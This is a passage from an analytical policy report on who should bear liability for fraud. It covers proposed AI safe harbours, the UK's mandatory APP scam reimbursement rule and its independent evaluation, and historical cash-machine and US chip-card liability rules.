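The search would prevent £9m of fraud, but under the knowledge rule it would cost the service £1.5m, made up of £0.5m for the search and £1m for losses from the accounts it left open. A good-faith clause removes the £1m. This may be enough for a company that already has a commercial reason to search, but it gives other companies no reason to spend the £0.5m. A duty to search gives them a reason, but someone must decide how thorough the search should be, and a company that fears falling short may close honest users' accounts too.

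Existing laws use versions of each approach. Under Section 230, a service's immunity does not depend on what it knows, so it can investigate freely or do nothing. A separate clause protects it when it removes objectionable material in good faith. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its exemption solely because it carries out voluntary investigations diligently and in good faith. This clause is narrower than the one in the table, because a host that finds illegal content must still act on it. The Act also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

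US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court applied this rule to a defendant that believed there was a high probability of wrongdoing and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The rule covers a company that turns off its misuse detection, but probably not one that never installed any.

It is often unclear when a model provider counts as knowing about misuse. Its software processes every request, but its employees don't read most of them. An automatic filter might rate a request as 60% likely to be part of a scam. If that score counts as knowledge, the provider has a reason to use a less sensitive filter or delete its records sooner. If only a human reviewer's conclusion counts, it has a reason to employ fewer reviewers. A duty to maintain reasonable monitoring avoids this problem better than any definition of knowledge, because the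 provider gains nothing by learning less.

### Safe harbours proposed for AI

Several legislators and scholars have proposed safe harbours for AI companies. The proposals differ in the harms they cover and, more importantly for misuse, in what a company must do to qualify for protection.

| Proposal | What earns protection | Claims it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, US Senate | Publishing technical documents and informing professional users | Errors when a professional uses the system for a client | Introduced in June 2025, not enacted |
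| SB 3444, Illinois | Publishing safety and transparency reports, without intent or recklessness | "Critical harms" from the most expensive models | Before the state senate in spring 2026 |
| SB 813, California | Certification by an approved private body | Personal injury and property damage | Stalled in committee in May 2025 |
| Ball's private-governance scheme | Certification by an approved private body | Injuries caused by customers' misuse | Scholarly proposal |

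#### Protection for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would give developers immunity from claims over errors made by AI that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes a system's training, performance and limits, and a specification of how the system should behave. It would have to update both promptly when it released a new version or discovered a new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover the developer's own recklessness or fraud, and the professional would remain responsible for checking the output. The bill would do almost nothing about deliberate misuse, such as scams, because it covers only professionals' use of AI to serve clients.

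Illinois SB 3444 covers misuse only when it causes harm on a very large scale. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage, and includes attacks in which someone uses a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. A developer that spent more than $100m on computing to train its model would not be liable for such harm if it had published the required reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

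Courts can easily verify disclosure, and it gives outsiders something to examine. But it is a weak condition for controlling misuse, because a company can earn protection by accurately describing poor safeguards. SB 3444 would also weaken the threat of damages for disasters that could bankrupt a developer, which that threat already deters too little. Its exception for recklessness would still leave a company liable for ignoring a known danger, but not for mere carelessness.

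#### Protection for certification

California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general approve private organisations that set safety standards, audit developers and certify their systems. Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Those categories do not include money lost to a scam, so certification would have given a voice service little protection against a claim for such a loss.

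*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a similar arrangement aimed directly at misuse. Developers that chose to join an approved private body and met its standards would be protected from tort claims over what their customers did with their models. The body could update its standards much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

Developers would choose, and presumably pay, their own certifier, so a lenient body would attract more business unless the government was willing to withdraw its approval. A certified company would also have little legal reason to go beyond the standard, just as under a negligence rule. If the standard fell behind scammers' methods, it would protect companies whose controls no longer worked.

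#### Protection for tested controls

A third approach would make protection depend on how well a control performs. For example, a tester might make 1,000 attempts to clone a voice without permission, and the company would keep its protection if its service blocked at least 950 of them. Under a disclosure rule, a voice-cloning company that used only a tick-box could qualify by publishing a complete account of it. Resemble AI's live-recording check, which Consumer Reports bypassed, might well fail a performance test.

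Such a test would also have to count lawful requests the service refused, or the company could pass by blocking nearly everything. The attempts would need to change often, because a company might otherwise prepare for the test and neglect the tricks scammers actually use. For downloadable weights, testers would have to check whether the safeguards still worked after retraining.

Texas has enacted a partial example. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage crime or self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave. The defence encourages companies to look for problems, but it applies only to enforcement by the state attorney general and does not require a company's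 controls to meet any particular standard. The Act also excuses a company when another person uses its system in a prohibited way, even if the company did nothing to prevent it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes protecting outside testers rather than model providers. It asks AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who probe their models in good faith, or to close those researchers' accounts. This would help reveal problems even if the developer preferred not to look for them, and publishing the findings would make it harder for the developer to claim it didn't know.

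All these schemes depend on companies facing liability outside them, as *Cox* illustrates. The risk of liability for physical injuries is high enough that developers might spend money to avoid it. But model providers are seldom liable for scams under US negligence law or the EU's product liability directive, so a voice service would gain little from meeting even the best-designed conditions. The AI LEAD Act would change that because it covers financial injury. With such a law in place, a safe harbour for tested consent checks could give the service a clear standard and a reason to meet it.

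## The UK evaluation of mandatory scam reimbursement

UK payment firms already bear the kind of liability for scams that voice services have mostly avoided. The Payment Systems Regulator introduced the reimbursement requirement for APP scams in October 2024 and commissioned a study of its first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). The study is a rare chance to check the economic models' prediction that an intermediary takes more care when it has to pay for fraud.

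### What the rule requires

The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay through Faster Payments, a system that moves money between UK accounts almost instantly. The Bank of England applies a similar rule to CHAPS, which people use for large same-day payments.

A victim reports the scam to her own bank (the sending firm), which has two hours to notify the firm that received the money. The sending firm normally has five business days to refund her, or up to 35 if it needs more information. It then recovers half of the refund from the receiving firm.

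Refunds are compulsory only up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct an excess of up to £100. In the voice-clone example, the mother who lost £10,000 would get back at least £9,900. Someone who lost £120,000 would bear at least £35,000 unless the sending firm chose to pay more. More than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below the cap.

A firm may also refuse a refund if the customer failed to meet the "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. The standard requires customers to consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, report the scam promptly (and within 13 months of the last payment), answer reasonable questions about the claim, and agree to a police report if asked. Neither this standard nor the excess applies to a customer whose vulnerability seriously affected their ability to protect themselves.

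The exclusions leave a larger gap in coverage than the cap does. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between accounts at the same firm, or transfers to another account the customer controls. It also excludes civil disputes, such as a complaint about the quality of building work. If the scammer had persuaded the mother to send her £10,000 to a foreign account, neither bank would have owed her anything under the rule.

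### The voluntary code it replaced

Before October 2024, many victims relied on a voluntary code that industry and consumer groups drew up in 2019. By 2022 the firms that had signed it handled around 90% of relevant payments. They promised to refund scam victims unless an exception applied, for example because the customer had taken too little notice of warnings. In 2023 they refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Firms outside the code refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

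Under the code, the sending firm paid the refund. The firm that held the scammer's account generally paid nothing, although only it could have refused to open that account.

| Firm's role in the payment | Share of losses before the rule | Share of reimbursable losses under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sending firm in the code | Most | Half |
| Sending firm outside the code | Little | Half |
| Receiving firm | Generally none | Half |

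The rule probably made each scam cheaper for sending firms that had signed the code. By Frontier Economics' measure, these firms refunded 64% of scam losses before the rule and 73% afterwards, but they can now recover half of each refund. If they always do so, their own share of losses has fallen from 64% to about 37%. Frontier's technical report accepts that the rule could weaken the incentives of firms that already refunded their customers. However, most of these firms also receive payments, and their share for scams on that side rose from almost nothing to as much as half.

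If liability drives precautions, the biggest changes should appear in how all firms handle incoming fraud and how firms outside the code handle outgoing fraud.

### How the evaluation worked

The regulator used its legal powers to obtain monthly data for April 2023 to September 2025 from 23 firms, which together carry about 95% of Faster Payments. Frontier also ran a voluntary survey, which received 15 responses, and held 25 interviews with payment firms, industry bodies, consumer groups, fraud-technology companies and others.

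Industry statistics usually count a scam when the firm closes the claim. Frontier counted it when the victim sent the money, because a claim closed in 2025 may concern a payment made in 2023, which the rule could not have prevented. But victims had not yet reported some of the most recent scams when Frontier collected its data. To make earlier and later periods comparable, Frontier included only the value of scams reported within six months of payment. For 2023, these scams made up 80% of the value reported by the time of the study.

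Frontier then divided the months into three periods. April to December 2023 was the period before the policy, January to September 2024 was a transition in which firms prepared for it, and October 2024 to September 2025 was its first year. The comparison uses a simple regression:

monthly scam value = α + β₁·(transition) + β₂·(first year) + summer adjustments + error

Here α is the usual monthly value before the policy, and β₂ is the average difference from that level once the rule was in force. The summer adjustments are separate terms for each month from June to September, because scam losses peak then. With 30 monthly figures, the regression can establish that losses were lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, but it cannot identify the cause.

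Frontier could not make the ideal comparison, between firms under the rule and similar firms outside it, because the rule applied to the whole market at once. Frontier also judged other countries too different to serve as a benchmark. It therefore relied on contribution analysis, which involves setting out each step by which a policy should work, gathering evidence on each step and considering other explanations.

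### The controls that firms added

Twenty of the 23 firms reported more in-house monitoring of outgoing payments to detect scams before the money left the customer's account, in some cases with machine-learning models that assess the risk of each payment. Around 15 changed their customer warnings, and eight introduced holds or pauses on suspicious payments. Many firms also stopped relying on simple thresholds, such as a warning on every payment above a set amount, and directed their checks at particular kinds of scam.

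Some customers ignore every on-screen warning, so firms hired specialist staff to phone them, which can take several calls and sometimes hours of conversation. One large firm spent £3.6m on extra staff for this work, and by 2025 it was detecting 53% of the value of attempted scams before the payment went through. Another bank added a display to its app that shows customers whether the bank is really calling them. Together with new detection rules, this cut reports of scammers impersonating the bank by more than 70%.

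Receiving firms concentrated on mule accounts, which criminals use to collect stolen money and move it on. They checked new customers more strictly, monitored incoming payments more closely and froze suspicious accounts sooner. Recovering the money remained difficult. Receiving firms returned funds equal to only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, though Frontier has no earlier figure to compare this with.

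#### What prompted the changes

The interviews fit the predicted pattern fairly well. One firm outside the code forecast that the rule would raise its yearly scam losses from a small sum to £15m or £20m. Its chief executive led a review that produced new detection models, a system for holding risky payments, and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm called its potential liability "the main driver behind the investment". Its losses were about half the forecast.

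A large code member gave a more mixed account. It had already planned its improvements to outgoing payments, including a new detection system. But it said that without the rule it would not have made major changes to its controls on mule accounts while another large programme was under way. This is informative because one firm was comparing an area where its liability had risen with one where it had not.

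Frontier's count of firms' actions is weaker evidence, because the difference is small and Frontier had to use its own judgement to classify the firms' written answers. Firms outside the code reported an average of about eight significant increases in activity, compared with seven for members. The difference was clearer for payment delays, which six of the 12 firms outside the code introduced or changed, compared with two of the 11 members.

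Firms also gave other reasons, including customer trust, more sophisticated scams and the cost of handling claims. The £3.6m staffing increase was part of a programme that began in 2021, well before the rule.

Liability also left some problems unsolved. A firm that closes a scammer's account often cannot alert other firms in real time, so the scammer opens another account elsewhere. Attempts to make data sharing compulsory have stalled, and some smaller firms doubt that it would be worth the cost. One firm described prevention as "almost non-existent" for small, single purchases because they look like ordinary shopping.

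#### Publishing the figures

The regulator had also begun publishing fraud and refund rates for the 14 largest banking groups in October 2023, and fraud rates for some smaller firms that received a lot of scam money. Customers might then leave the worst performers, or managers might act to avoid embarrassment.

Most interviewees did not mention the figures until Frontier asked about them. Firms used them mainly to compare themselves with competitors, though a few smaller ones worried about bad press or extra attention from regulators. Frontier's analysis of account-switching data found no clear sign that the lowest-ranked firms lost more customers. Transparency seems to have helped managers argue for spending on prevention, but it did little by itself to change firms' behaviour.

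### The fall in scams

After the summer adjustments, scam losses were 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £6.1m a month or £73m a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1m sent through Faster Payments, so a drop in payments does not explain the fall.

The number of scam payments fell less steadily. It averaged 39,600 a month before the policy and 34,700 in the first year, but by June 2025 it had climbed to 44,600, higher than the 2023 peak. Frontier attributes the increase mainly to purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, and to a lesser extent to advance-fee scams. Some firms also said that fraudsters had begun asking for several small payments to avoid the new checks on large ones.

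The results varied widely between firms. Before the policy, the firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the lowest.

| Firms, by fraud rate before the policy | Change in incoming fraud rate | Change in outgoing fraud rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest | Falls of 52% to 94% | Falls of 43% to 88% |
| Five lowest | Falls of 23% at most, and none at some firms | From a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

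Frontier regards this as important evidence that the rule worked, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose from compulsory refunds.

Victims also recovered more of their money. Firms refunded 65% of all scam losses by value after the rule, up from 54%, and firms outside the code raised their rate from 16% to 35%. Individual firms' rates still ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently and some have more customer losses that fall outside the rule. But firms also apply the rule differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because it judged that the customer had not been cautious enough, while others never used that exception.

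### Scams outside the rule

A fraudster who can no longer use a UK mule account may ask the victim to send money abroad instead. Annual losses by personal customers to international APP scams were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, but rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. Displacement is a plausible explanation because the losses began to rise as firms prepared for the rule, but Frontier could not tell how much of the increase would have happened anyway. Some of the new controls on outgoing payments may also have stopped international scams, which would have reduced these losses.

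Losses to scams that send money to crypto exchanges grew even more, from about £59m in 2023 to £153m in 2025. The rule excludes these payments too, so banks have less reason to stop them. But the losses were already growing in 2023, before the regulator settled the final rules, and crypto use was also growing. Losses grew faster during the transition, then fell slightly after compulsory refunds began in October 2024, although the number of cases kept rising. If the start of refunds had driven fraudsters to crypto, losses should have risen most after that date. Fraudsters could still have started moving to crypto earlier, when firms first tightened their controls.

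The crypto figures are also rough, because Frontier scaled them up from 13 firms with a little over half the market. Subtracting the whole £94m increase from the benefits would count much of it twice, because many firms already include crypto scams in the data behind the £73m fall.

There was no general surge in fraud through other channels. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission, were £709m in 2023 and £703m in 2025. Within that total, card fraud rose by £44m and remote banking fraud fell by £48m. Scams between accounts at the same firm grew from under 2,000 to nearly 18,000, though losses did not rise as much.

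Most of Frontier's interviewees believed that fraudsters had moved at least some of their activity to other payment methods. Frontier also cites a 2025 study by Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller of 1.19 million posts on cybercrime forums, which found more discussion of ways around anti-fraud technology after that technology was introduced. This evidence makes some displacement very likely but does not measure how much occurred.

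### Costs and net benefit

Payment firms spent an extra £44m to £56m a year on the policies, excluding refunds. Of this, £31m to £42m went on fraud prevention and the rest on handling claims, resolving disputes, reporting and compliance. Frontier scaled these estimates up from 17 firms' answers, and the firms found it hard to separate the cost of the rule from what they would have spent anyway.

Total refunds stayed about the same because a higher refund rate offset the fall in fraud. The change ranged from £14m a year less at one firm to £18m more at another. For one firm, the increase equalled 2.6% of revenue.

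Frontier's main estimate sets the £73m fall in scams against firms' extra costs. It then adds two less certain items.

| Item | Effect, £m a year | Net benefit so far, £m a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in scams reported within six months | +73 | 73 |
| Firms' prevention and administration costs | −44 to −56 | 17 to 29 |
| Assumed fall in scams reported later | +18 | 35 to 47 |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 | −4 to 8 |

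The £18m is an extrapolation that assumes the 20% of scam value reported after six months fell at the same rate as the roughly 80% reported earlier, which would make the full reduction £91m. The £39m is an upper limit on displacement to international payments. If the rule caused only half of the £39m growth, the net benefit would be about £16m to £28m.

Frontier believes the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule as more people paid online and criminals used AI. That is possible, but the recent trend does not clearly support it, since consumers' losses to APP scams had already fallen from £485m in 2022 to £460m in 2023.

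The main estimate attributes the whole £73m fall to the rule, although Frontier says elsewhere only that the rule caused at least part of it. If the policies caused all the extra costs, the rule would have to account for between 60% and 77% of the fall to cover them.

Two omissions could change the result considerably. The first is the cost of blocking legitimate payments. Before the rule began, the regulator put that cost at £6m to £25m a year, but Frontier did not estimate it. Subtracting it from the last row of the table would give a range from a £29m loss to a £2m gain. Frontier found that payments had become less convenient, mainly for riskier transactions such as crypto and international transfers, but saw no sign that people used Faster Payments less.

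The second omission is distress, which a refund does not remove. Frontier estimates that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year and that about 29,600 fewer people suffered lasting emotional harm. Valuing that harm at even £1,000 a person would add almost £30m to the benefits, so the financial figures alone do not show whether the rule was worthwhile.

### Whether customers became less careful

Compulsory refunds could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. Some payment firms were convinced this had happened. One described a customer who no longer bothers to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace, because the bank will refund the money if the trainers never arrive. Consumer groups strongly rejected the idea.

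Frontier found no evidence of a general change in consumer behaviour. In a January 2025 survey of 1,509 people, only 24% knew about the policy, so most were unlikely to be relying on it. About half of the scam victims surveyed had not tried to get their money back. The share of claims from repeat claimants was rising, but that trend began before the rule and did not speed up afterwards.

Firms rejected around 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. This low rate is only limited evidence against moral hazard, because the standard is gross negligence and customers can become much less careful without reaching it. Some firms also said the exception was hard to use, and nobody recorded comparable rejections before the rule. The recent growth in purchase scams is consistent with moral hazard, but it could equally reflect fraudsters' preference for small payments, which attract less attention.

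Another possible side effect is false claims, in which customers invent or misrepresent scams to get refunds. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter among 18 firms. The whole increase came from medium-sized and large firms outside the code. Confirmed cases remained rare, at 0.5% of claims by value.

So far, there is little evidence that refunds make people reckless, but the evidence comes mostly from a period when few people knew about the policy. The same survey found that 53% of people who had received a refund were confident of being refunded if they sent money to a fraudster, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims. People could become less cautious as more of them learn about the rule or receive refunds.

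### Did the rule cause the fall?

When Frontier's findings came out, the Payment Systems Regulator said that scam losses had fallen by £73m a year "due to the policy". Frontier itself was more cautious. It called the rule a key driver of the fall but said it could not be definitive about the size of the effect.

#### Preparation before the start date

Some firms improved their controls before October 2024, so a comparison with the months just before the rule would understate its effect. Frontier allows for this with a transition period, and the result is not very sensitive to its start date. Starting the period three months earlier raises the estimated fall to £7.0m a month (£84m a year), and starting it three months later lowers the estimate to £5.5m a month (£66m a year).

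But the transition also makes the causal claim harder to disprove, because Frontier can attribute a decline after October 2024 to the rule and an earlier one to preparation for it. The number of APP cases fell by 20% in 2024, and the rule was not in force for most of that year. According to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, attributed the fall to better detection technology and growing public awareness. The better detection could have been a response to the coming rule or part of an existing trend.

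#### Other measures at the same time

In October 2024, the same month the rule took effect, the regulator also extended Confirmation of Payee, a service that checks whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. The largest banks had used it since 2020, so Frontier expects that most of its effect came before the study. But the later extensions reached smaller firms and could have contributed to some of the large falls among them.

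On 30 October 2024, a new law gave firms more time to hold payments when they suspected fraud. The law and the reimbursement rule may have worked together, since the rule gave firms a financial reason to use the extra time. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms behave, was also pressing firms to improve their controls on mule accounts. The data cannot separate the effects of the rule, the law and this pressure.

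#### Scams that victims report late

UK Finance (2026) responded to the evaluation on the day it was published. It objected that counting scams by payment date under-reports those that victims discover slowly, particularly investment and romance scams. Its own figures, based on the date firms close claims, show APP fraud rising by 19% in 2025. Its annual report (UK Finance, 2026) put the total at £576.4m, including £221.5m from investment scams, which had risen by 40%.

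Both sets of figures can be right. Victims may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many claims closed in 2025 probably concern payments made before the rule took effect. Frontier's method is better in principle for judging a policy that began on a particular date. But it leaves out many of the scams in dispute, and Frontier concedes that it cannot draw conclusions about them.

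Frontier argues that these scams probably fell at least as much as others, because the larger sums involved give firms a stronger reason to act. But firms may still fail to stop them. Firms told Frontier that victims of investment and romance scams are among the hardest to persuade, because the scammer may have spent months winning their trust. If late-reported scams did not fall at all, the £18m disappears and the net result is a loss of £10m to £22m a year, assuming again that the rule caused all the growth in international scams.

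Investment scams do not fully explain the rise in claims either. When Frontier sorted its data by claim date, claims were about 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures rose by 21% over the same period even without investment scams. Frontier correctly takes this as confirmation that the two sources are consistent, but it also means that claims for other scams were increasing. Romance scams may explain part of the rise, since victims report them late too. Growth in scam payments from spring 2025 may explain another part, since it came towards the end of Frontier's study year and so had only a limited effect on the yearly average.

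Purchase scams raise a similar doubt. Victims usually notice quickly that their goods have not arrived, yet UK Finance recorded 20% higher losses to these scams in 2025 than in 2024. Losses could still have been lower than in 2023, but the increase suggests that the early improvement may not have lasted for this kind of fraud.

#### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean could also explain the large falls at the worst firms. A firm's fraud rate depends partly on its controls and partly on chance, such as whether a criminal gang finds a weakness in its systems. Suppose a firm normally receives £300 of scam money per £1m of payments, but a gang doubles that to £600 in 2023 and then moves on. The firm's rate will fall by 50% even if the firm does nothing. This effect is present in any comparison that selects firms for their unusually bad figures. For the same reason, some firms with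 unusually good figures can be expected to get worse.

Frontier's results show that pattern. The risk is greater because Frontier chose some of the 23 firms for their high fraud rates in earlier data, and ranked the firms by their rates in the same months of 2023 that it used as the baseline for measuring change. Chance affects small firms most, because a few large scams can change their rates a great deal.

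Chance is unlikely to explain everything. Differences of 25 to 40 times between firms are too large to be mostly luck, and falls of up to 94% would require extraordinary luck. Several firms also described specific controls they had introduced because of the rule. A fairer test would rank firms by their fraud rates in one period, such as 2022, and measure the change starting from a later one, so that a temporary spike in 2022 would not exaggerate the fall that followed.

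Regression to the mean at individual firms weakens the argument that the rule caused the 21% fall across the market, because that argument depends on the firms with the strongest incentives having improved the most. It does not cast doubt on the fall itself, since the data cover nearly all payments. Without that pattern, the case that the rule caused the fall rests mainly on what firms said about their own decisions. Their accounts are detailed and often unflattering, since the firms admitted that money rather than concern for customers prompted the work. But they were speaking to consultants working for their regulator, and they had a reason to stress how much they were already doing, because they want technology and telecoms companies to share the burden.

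The rule very probably led firms to strengthen their controls, particularly on incoming payments. It probably also reduced the scams it covers, though the reduction could be well below £73m a year. Whether it reduced total fraud is uncertain, because that depends on how much fraud shifted elsewhere and how many scams victims had not yet reported.

### Figures since the evaluation

The Payment Systems Regulator's public dashboard, updated on 30 July 2026, covers the 18 months to the end of March. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that period, of which 301,500 qualified for a refund. Firms returned £316m, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, and closed 82% of all claims within five business days. They rejected 3% because the customer had not been cautious enough, and that share fell to 2% in the first quarter of 2026.

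The regulator's 88% is higher than Frontier's 65% because it excludes claims that firms reject or consider outside the rule. Frontier's figure better reflects how much scam victims recover overall. The regulator accepts that the outcome still depends partly on the victim's bank, and has promised to consult before the end of 2026 on applying the rule more consistently.

Refunds reached £72.6m in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter since the rule began. Qualifying claims rose 5% from the previous quarter but were 6% lower than in the third quarter of 2025. These figures show that the refund system works, but they are weak evidence about prevention, since refunds can rise because of more fraud as well as better treatment of victims.

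UK Finance's latest figures are less encouraging. PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* reports that APP losses rose by 12% to £257.5m in the first half of 2025. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that they rose by another 22% to £316m in the first half of 2026, while unauthorised fraud fell by 2%. The APP total includes business and international payments that the rule does not cover, and it still counts scams by the date firms close the claim.

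Late reporting will become a weaker explanation for these increases. If victims take about 18 months to report an investment scam, many of the claims that firms closed in early 2026 concerned payments made in the second half of 2024, around the time the rule began. Claims closed from late 2026 onwards should mostly concern payments made under the rule. If investment losses are still rising then, Frontier's assumption that late-reported scams fell along with the others will be hard to defend.

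## Other payment rules that moved fraud losses

The UK evaluation had no exempt firms to compare against, but older payment rules allow some comparisons of this kind. The US and Britain once had opposite rules for disputed cash withdrawals, and a later US rule made some shops liable for counterfeit-card fraud while exempting others. Newer schemes in Singapore, the EU and Australia extend liability to telecoms companies or online platforms, but only Singapore's is fully in force.

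### Cash machines in the US and Britain

In the early 1990s, a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal fared much better in the US than in Britain. Ross Anderson, in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), explained that a US court had believed a customer over her bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund every disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks generally insisted that their systems were never at fault, and that customers who complained were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card.

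*Information Security Economics* reports that British banks, despite avoiding liability, spent more on security than US banks and still suffered more fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that this puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard. On this account, British banks became careless because the law let them pass the losses to customers.

A bank can spend heavily on security and still be careless if it guards against the wrong threat. Anderson found that designers had prepared for expert attacks on encryption, while most frauds exploited mistakes in how banks installed and ran their systems. For example, he estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches could expect about two staff thefts of cards and PINs every working day. The resulting withdrawals were usually made near the customer's home, which the banks took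 as a sign that the customer had been careless. Because the banks turned complaints away, they also had no central record from which they might have learned otherwise.

US banks had to refund each unexplained withdrawal, which gave them a reason to find the cause. Anderson credits the refund rule with encouraging the use of encryption and video cameras. The rule also led to some false claims, but these cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

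British estimates of the error rate for cash withdrawals rose once the banks had to defend them. In June 1992 a minister said publicly that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. The official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000 during a group lawsuit against the banks. Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000, which would give someone who withdraws cash once a week for 50 years roughly a one in four chance of encountering an error.

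The comparison fits the prediction that a company takes more care when it has to pay for fraud losses, but it does not measure the effect. Anderson gives no comparable fraud rates for the two countries, which also differed in other ways, and he was advising the customers who were suing the British banks. Not all US banks were careful. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 processing centres had installed the secure hardware that the card networks expected them to use.

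### The US chip-card rule

Cards with only a magnetic stripe are easy to copy, while chip cards are very hard to copy because they create a new code for each payment. By 2011 many countries had moved to chips, often because governments required it, but the US had not. US card networks such as Visa and Mastercard then announced that from 1 October 2015 they would change who paid for losses from counterfeit cards used in shops. Until then, the bank that issued the card had generally paid.

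| | Shop has a chip terminal | Shop has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has issued a chip card | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| Bank has not issued a chip card | Bank pays | Bank pays |

This is close to a negligence rule with a single precaution that everyone knows in advance. It also solves a coordination problem, because a chip is useless without a terminal that can read it. Suppose counterfeits cost a bank $10m a year at a group of shops, and chip cards and terminals together would cut that to $1m. If the bank and the shops split losses equally, neither would save anything by acting alone. Under the 2015 rule, the bank can shift the $10m to the shops by issuing chip cards. The shops can then avoid that loss by installing terminals, which leaves the bank with the remaining $1m.

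According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, payments that used a chip in both the card and the terminal rose from less than 5% of in-person credit and debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Some of this growth would presumably have happened without the rule, but shops that delayed faced clearly higher fraud losses. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) used data from companies that process card payments for merchants. In the rule's first year, merchants lost more than $9 to fraud for every $10,000 of magnetic-stripe sales, compared with about two cents for chip sales.

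Merchants' overall loss rate on in-person payments without a PIN was six times as high as before the rule. Total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments had not increased, so Hayashi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the transfer of liability. Some of the shops that paid had already bought chip terminals but were waiting for certification. They could do little more to avoid the loss, so charging them did not encourage further precautions. Visa later softened the rule, for example by stopping banks from passing on counterfeit losses of less than $25.

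Petrol stations are a useful comparison because the networks gave them at least five more years to adopt chips. The rate at which banks charged fraud back to them also rose, even though their liability had not changed. Hayashi and colleagues think fraudsters were probably exploiting magnetic stripes while they still could. If so, the rising losses at petrol stations may include fraud that had moved from shops with chip terminals.

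#### Counterfeit fraud after 2015

Estimates of how far counterfeit fraud fell vary by source. A Federal Reserve (2018) survey of card networks covered the first year, and Visa (2019) published figures from its own records. The Kansas City Fed used reports from large banks that issue debit cards, and separated payments on networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, from payments on networks that traditionally required a PIN.

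| Source and payments covered | Period | Counterfeit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, credit and debit cards | 2015 to 2016 | Fell from $3.0bn to $2.6bn |
| Visa, all US merchants | September 2015 to March 2019 | Fell by 62% |
| Visa, merchants with chip terminals | September 2015 to March 2019 | Fell by 87% |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, debit cards on signature networks | 2015, 2017 and 2021 | $9.00, $6.60 and $9.10 per $10,000 spent in person |
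| Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, debit cards on PIN networks | 2015, 2017 and 2021 | $3.20, $4.40 and $1.70 per $10,000 spent in person |

Visa helped design the rule and had an interest in showing that it worked. Its 87% figure covers only merchants that had completed the change, so it leaves out fraud that moved to merchants that hadn't. The 62% figure is the better guide because it includes all merchants that accepted Visa cards.

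Even that figure appears to conflict with the debit data, which show no lasting improvement on the signature networks. Both can be accurate, because Visa included credit cards and stopped counting in early 2019, while the debit series excludes prepaid cards and continues to 2021. Counterfeiting may have fallen at first and then risen again. The Kansas City Fed suggests that criminals were stealing more card data with devices hidden in cash machines and fuel pumps. They can put that data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, which makes a chip terminal read the magnetic stripe instead.

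This points to a weakness in the networks' rule. A shop with a chip terminal avoided liability even if the terminal still accepted magnetic stripes, and the issuing bank generally paid for fraud on fallback payments, in which a chip card is swiped instead. The rule therefore encouraged shops to install chip terminals but gave them no further reason to stop accepting magnetic stripes. Australia and France had counterfeit losses of only about ten cents per $10,000 in 2021.

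Chips also do little to stop a thief from using a stolen card if the shop does not ask for a PIN. Losses from lost and stolen debit cards on signature networks nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000. On PIN networks, they rose only from $1.10 to $1.60.

#### Fraud without the card present

Criminals who can no longer use a counterfeit card in a shop may use stolen card details online instead. In the first year of the chip rule, in-person card fraud fell by $0.8bn while remote fraud rose by $1.2bn, from $3.4bn to $4.6bn, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of card networks. Total card fraud rose from $7.1bn to $7.5bn, but card spending also grew, so the overall fraud rate barely changed.

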